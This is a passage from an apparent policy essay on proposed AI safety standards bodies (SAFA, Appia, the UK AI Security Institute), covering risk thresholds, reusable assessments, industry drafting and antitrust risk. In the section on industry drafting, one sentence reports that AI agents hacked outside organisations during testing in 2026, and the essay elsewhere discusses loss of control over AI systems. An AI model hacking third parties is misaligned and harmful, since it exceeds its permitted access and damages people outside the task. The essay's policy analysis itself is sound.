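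On other subjects, existing commitments offer little to copy. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost none described a way to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. On loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. These were directions for development, though a reader could mistake them for safeguards already in place. If SAFA only standardised existing commitments, these gaps would remain, and it would need to list them openly.

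The vague wording is also convenient for companies. California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to write "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause development if a model passes this threshold," because the weaker wording commits them to almost nothing that a prosecutor can test. A common standard could reduce this incentive, because a company could no longer gain an advantage over its competitors by promising less.

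### Appia and reusable assessments

OpenAI also joined the Appia Foundation as a founding member in June 2026. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software projects, hosts Appia. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria that an outside assessor can use. SAFA is meant to write rules for frontier developers, whereas Appia is meant to help assessors check whether every company that contributes to an AI product follows existing rules.

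Suppose a hospital wants to buy a program that summarises patients' records. A small company wrote the program, OpenAI built the underlying model, and another company runs the data centre. Each company may have evidence from a different assessor in a different format. With common criteria, an assessor could examine the model once, and the hospital could reuse the results along with those for the program and the data centre. Governments could also accept assessments from other countries more easily.

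Reusing a model's assessment saves money but can spread mistakes. If the assessor missed a weakness, every product built on that model would have the same gap in its evidence. A model may also behave differently once a company connects it to patients' records, so somebody still has to test the complete product.

OpenAI has set out what a frontier assessment should disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, how the testers tried to bring out its capabilities, what resources they had, and how they checked the results. The list is close to STREAM's reporting criteria for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which suggests that experts increasingly agree on how to report a test. But assessment criteria cannot supply a limit that the standard leaves out. If a standard lets a developer decide how much risk is acceptable, an Appia assessor can check only that the developer set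 a limit and followed it.

### The UK institute's plan to start from practice

The UK's AI Security Institute has chosen an approach that gives government a larger role. On 12 October 2026, it set out a plan to develop best practice with AI developers, which could later inform formal standards. The institute could start without waiting for a standards committee, and a committee could later build on its work.

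This resembles the IAEA's "bottom-up" period before 1996 more than NIST's zero drafts, which begin with a text. Developers working with the British institute could try a practice on real models before anyone writes a standard about it. If the practice slowed engineers down without catching any problems, the institute could change it in weeks, while a committee that discovered this after publication might need years.

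The institute also tests frontier models itself. OpenAI says its work with the British and American institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. An organisation with this experience is harder to mislead about what is technically feasible. However, the institute depends on developers' cooperation, so it has a reason to avoid practices they strongly dislike. Best practice from this work will also reflect what a few companies are able and willing to do. Charities, smaller developers and other countries may not get a vote until the text reaches a formal committee, and by then companies can argue that changing it would disrupt a working system.

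### Why companies might write better standards

Engineers at frontier developers have seen firsthand which safeguards fail and which tests give misleading results. A committee without them could easily recommend a sensible-sounding practice that does not work. But developers can share this knowledge without controlling the vote. The UL 4600 panel, for example, also included an insurer and a consumer group, and it still finished in under two years.

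Companies can also act quickly, since three founders can agree on a text faster than dozens of national bodies. SAFA's backers hoped to open it within about six months of Hassabis's proposal. However, opening an organisation is easier than writing a standard. Guidelight published two standards without a large company's backing while SAFA was still under discussion.

The best argument for industry drafting is access to unreleased models. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 did so during testing, so a body that examined only released products would have been too late. SAFA's founders could give it access to models from the start of training. Companies now grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. SAFA would improve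 on this only if its members agreed in writing to give up that discretion. They could do the same for a government institute or an independent auditor, so the need for access is a stronger argument for the companies' cooperation than for their control of the standard.

### Dominance, weak minimums and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez has an interest in this too, since his company's framework scored lowest of the 12, but he could still be right about participation.

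SAFA would also define which models count as "frontier" and therefore need an evaluation. If an evaluation cost $2 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend a tenth of that revenue on it. The founders could set the threshold low enough to burden such competitors. Under the reported plan, however, Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round. They would avoid the cost of evaluation but could also miss the chance to influence the first standards, which might apply to them later. SAFA could answer much of this criticism by following ANSI's rules on balance, which would normally limit developers to a third of the votes.

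Companies that write their own rules may also agree on little more than what all of them already do. If SAFA needed unanimity among its founders, a single company could block any practice it had not adopted. A minimum standard doesn't stop anyone from doing more, and even a modest one would improve on most current frameworks. But a weak minimum can do harm if a court treats it as the measure of reasonable care. A company sued over damage that a stricter practice would have prevented could then cite its compliance with SAFA's standard as a defense.

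Antitrust law is a risk for SAFA's founders. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit, which failed by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel company behind the plan was not immune from antitrust law. Developers of open models could bring a similar case if SAFA's rules shut them out without a good safety reason.

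FINRA is less exposed to this antitrust risk because the SEC supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the commissions that the New York Stock Exchange had fixed for its members, because the SEC had authority over those commissions. SAFA's founders would give up this protection by going ahead without federal oversight. They could still defend themselves by following an open, balanced procedure.

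How much this matters depends on what SAFA tries to standardise. Competitors can agree fairly safely on how to report an incident or what qualifications an auditor needs. An agreement to develop AI more slowly is riskier, because it could look like a deal to restrict supply. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the idea. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as a starting point for shared standards. Legislators could avoid this legal problem by authorising such limits. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would let the government's testing centre require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.
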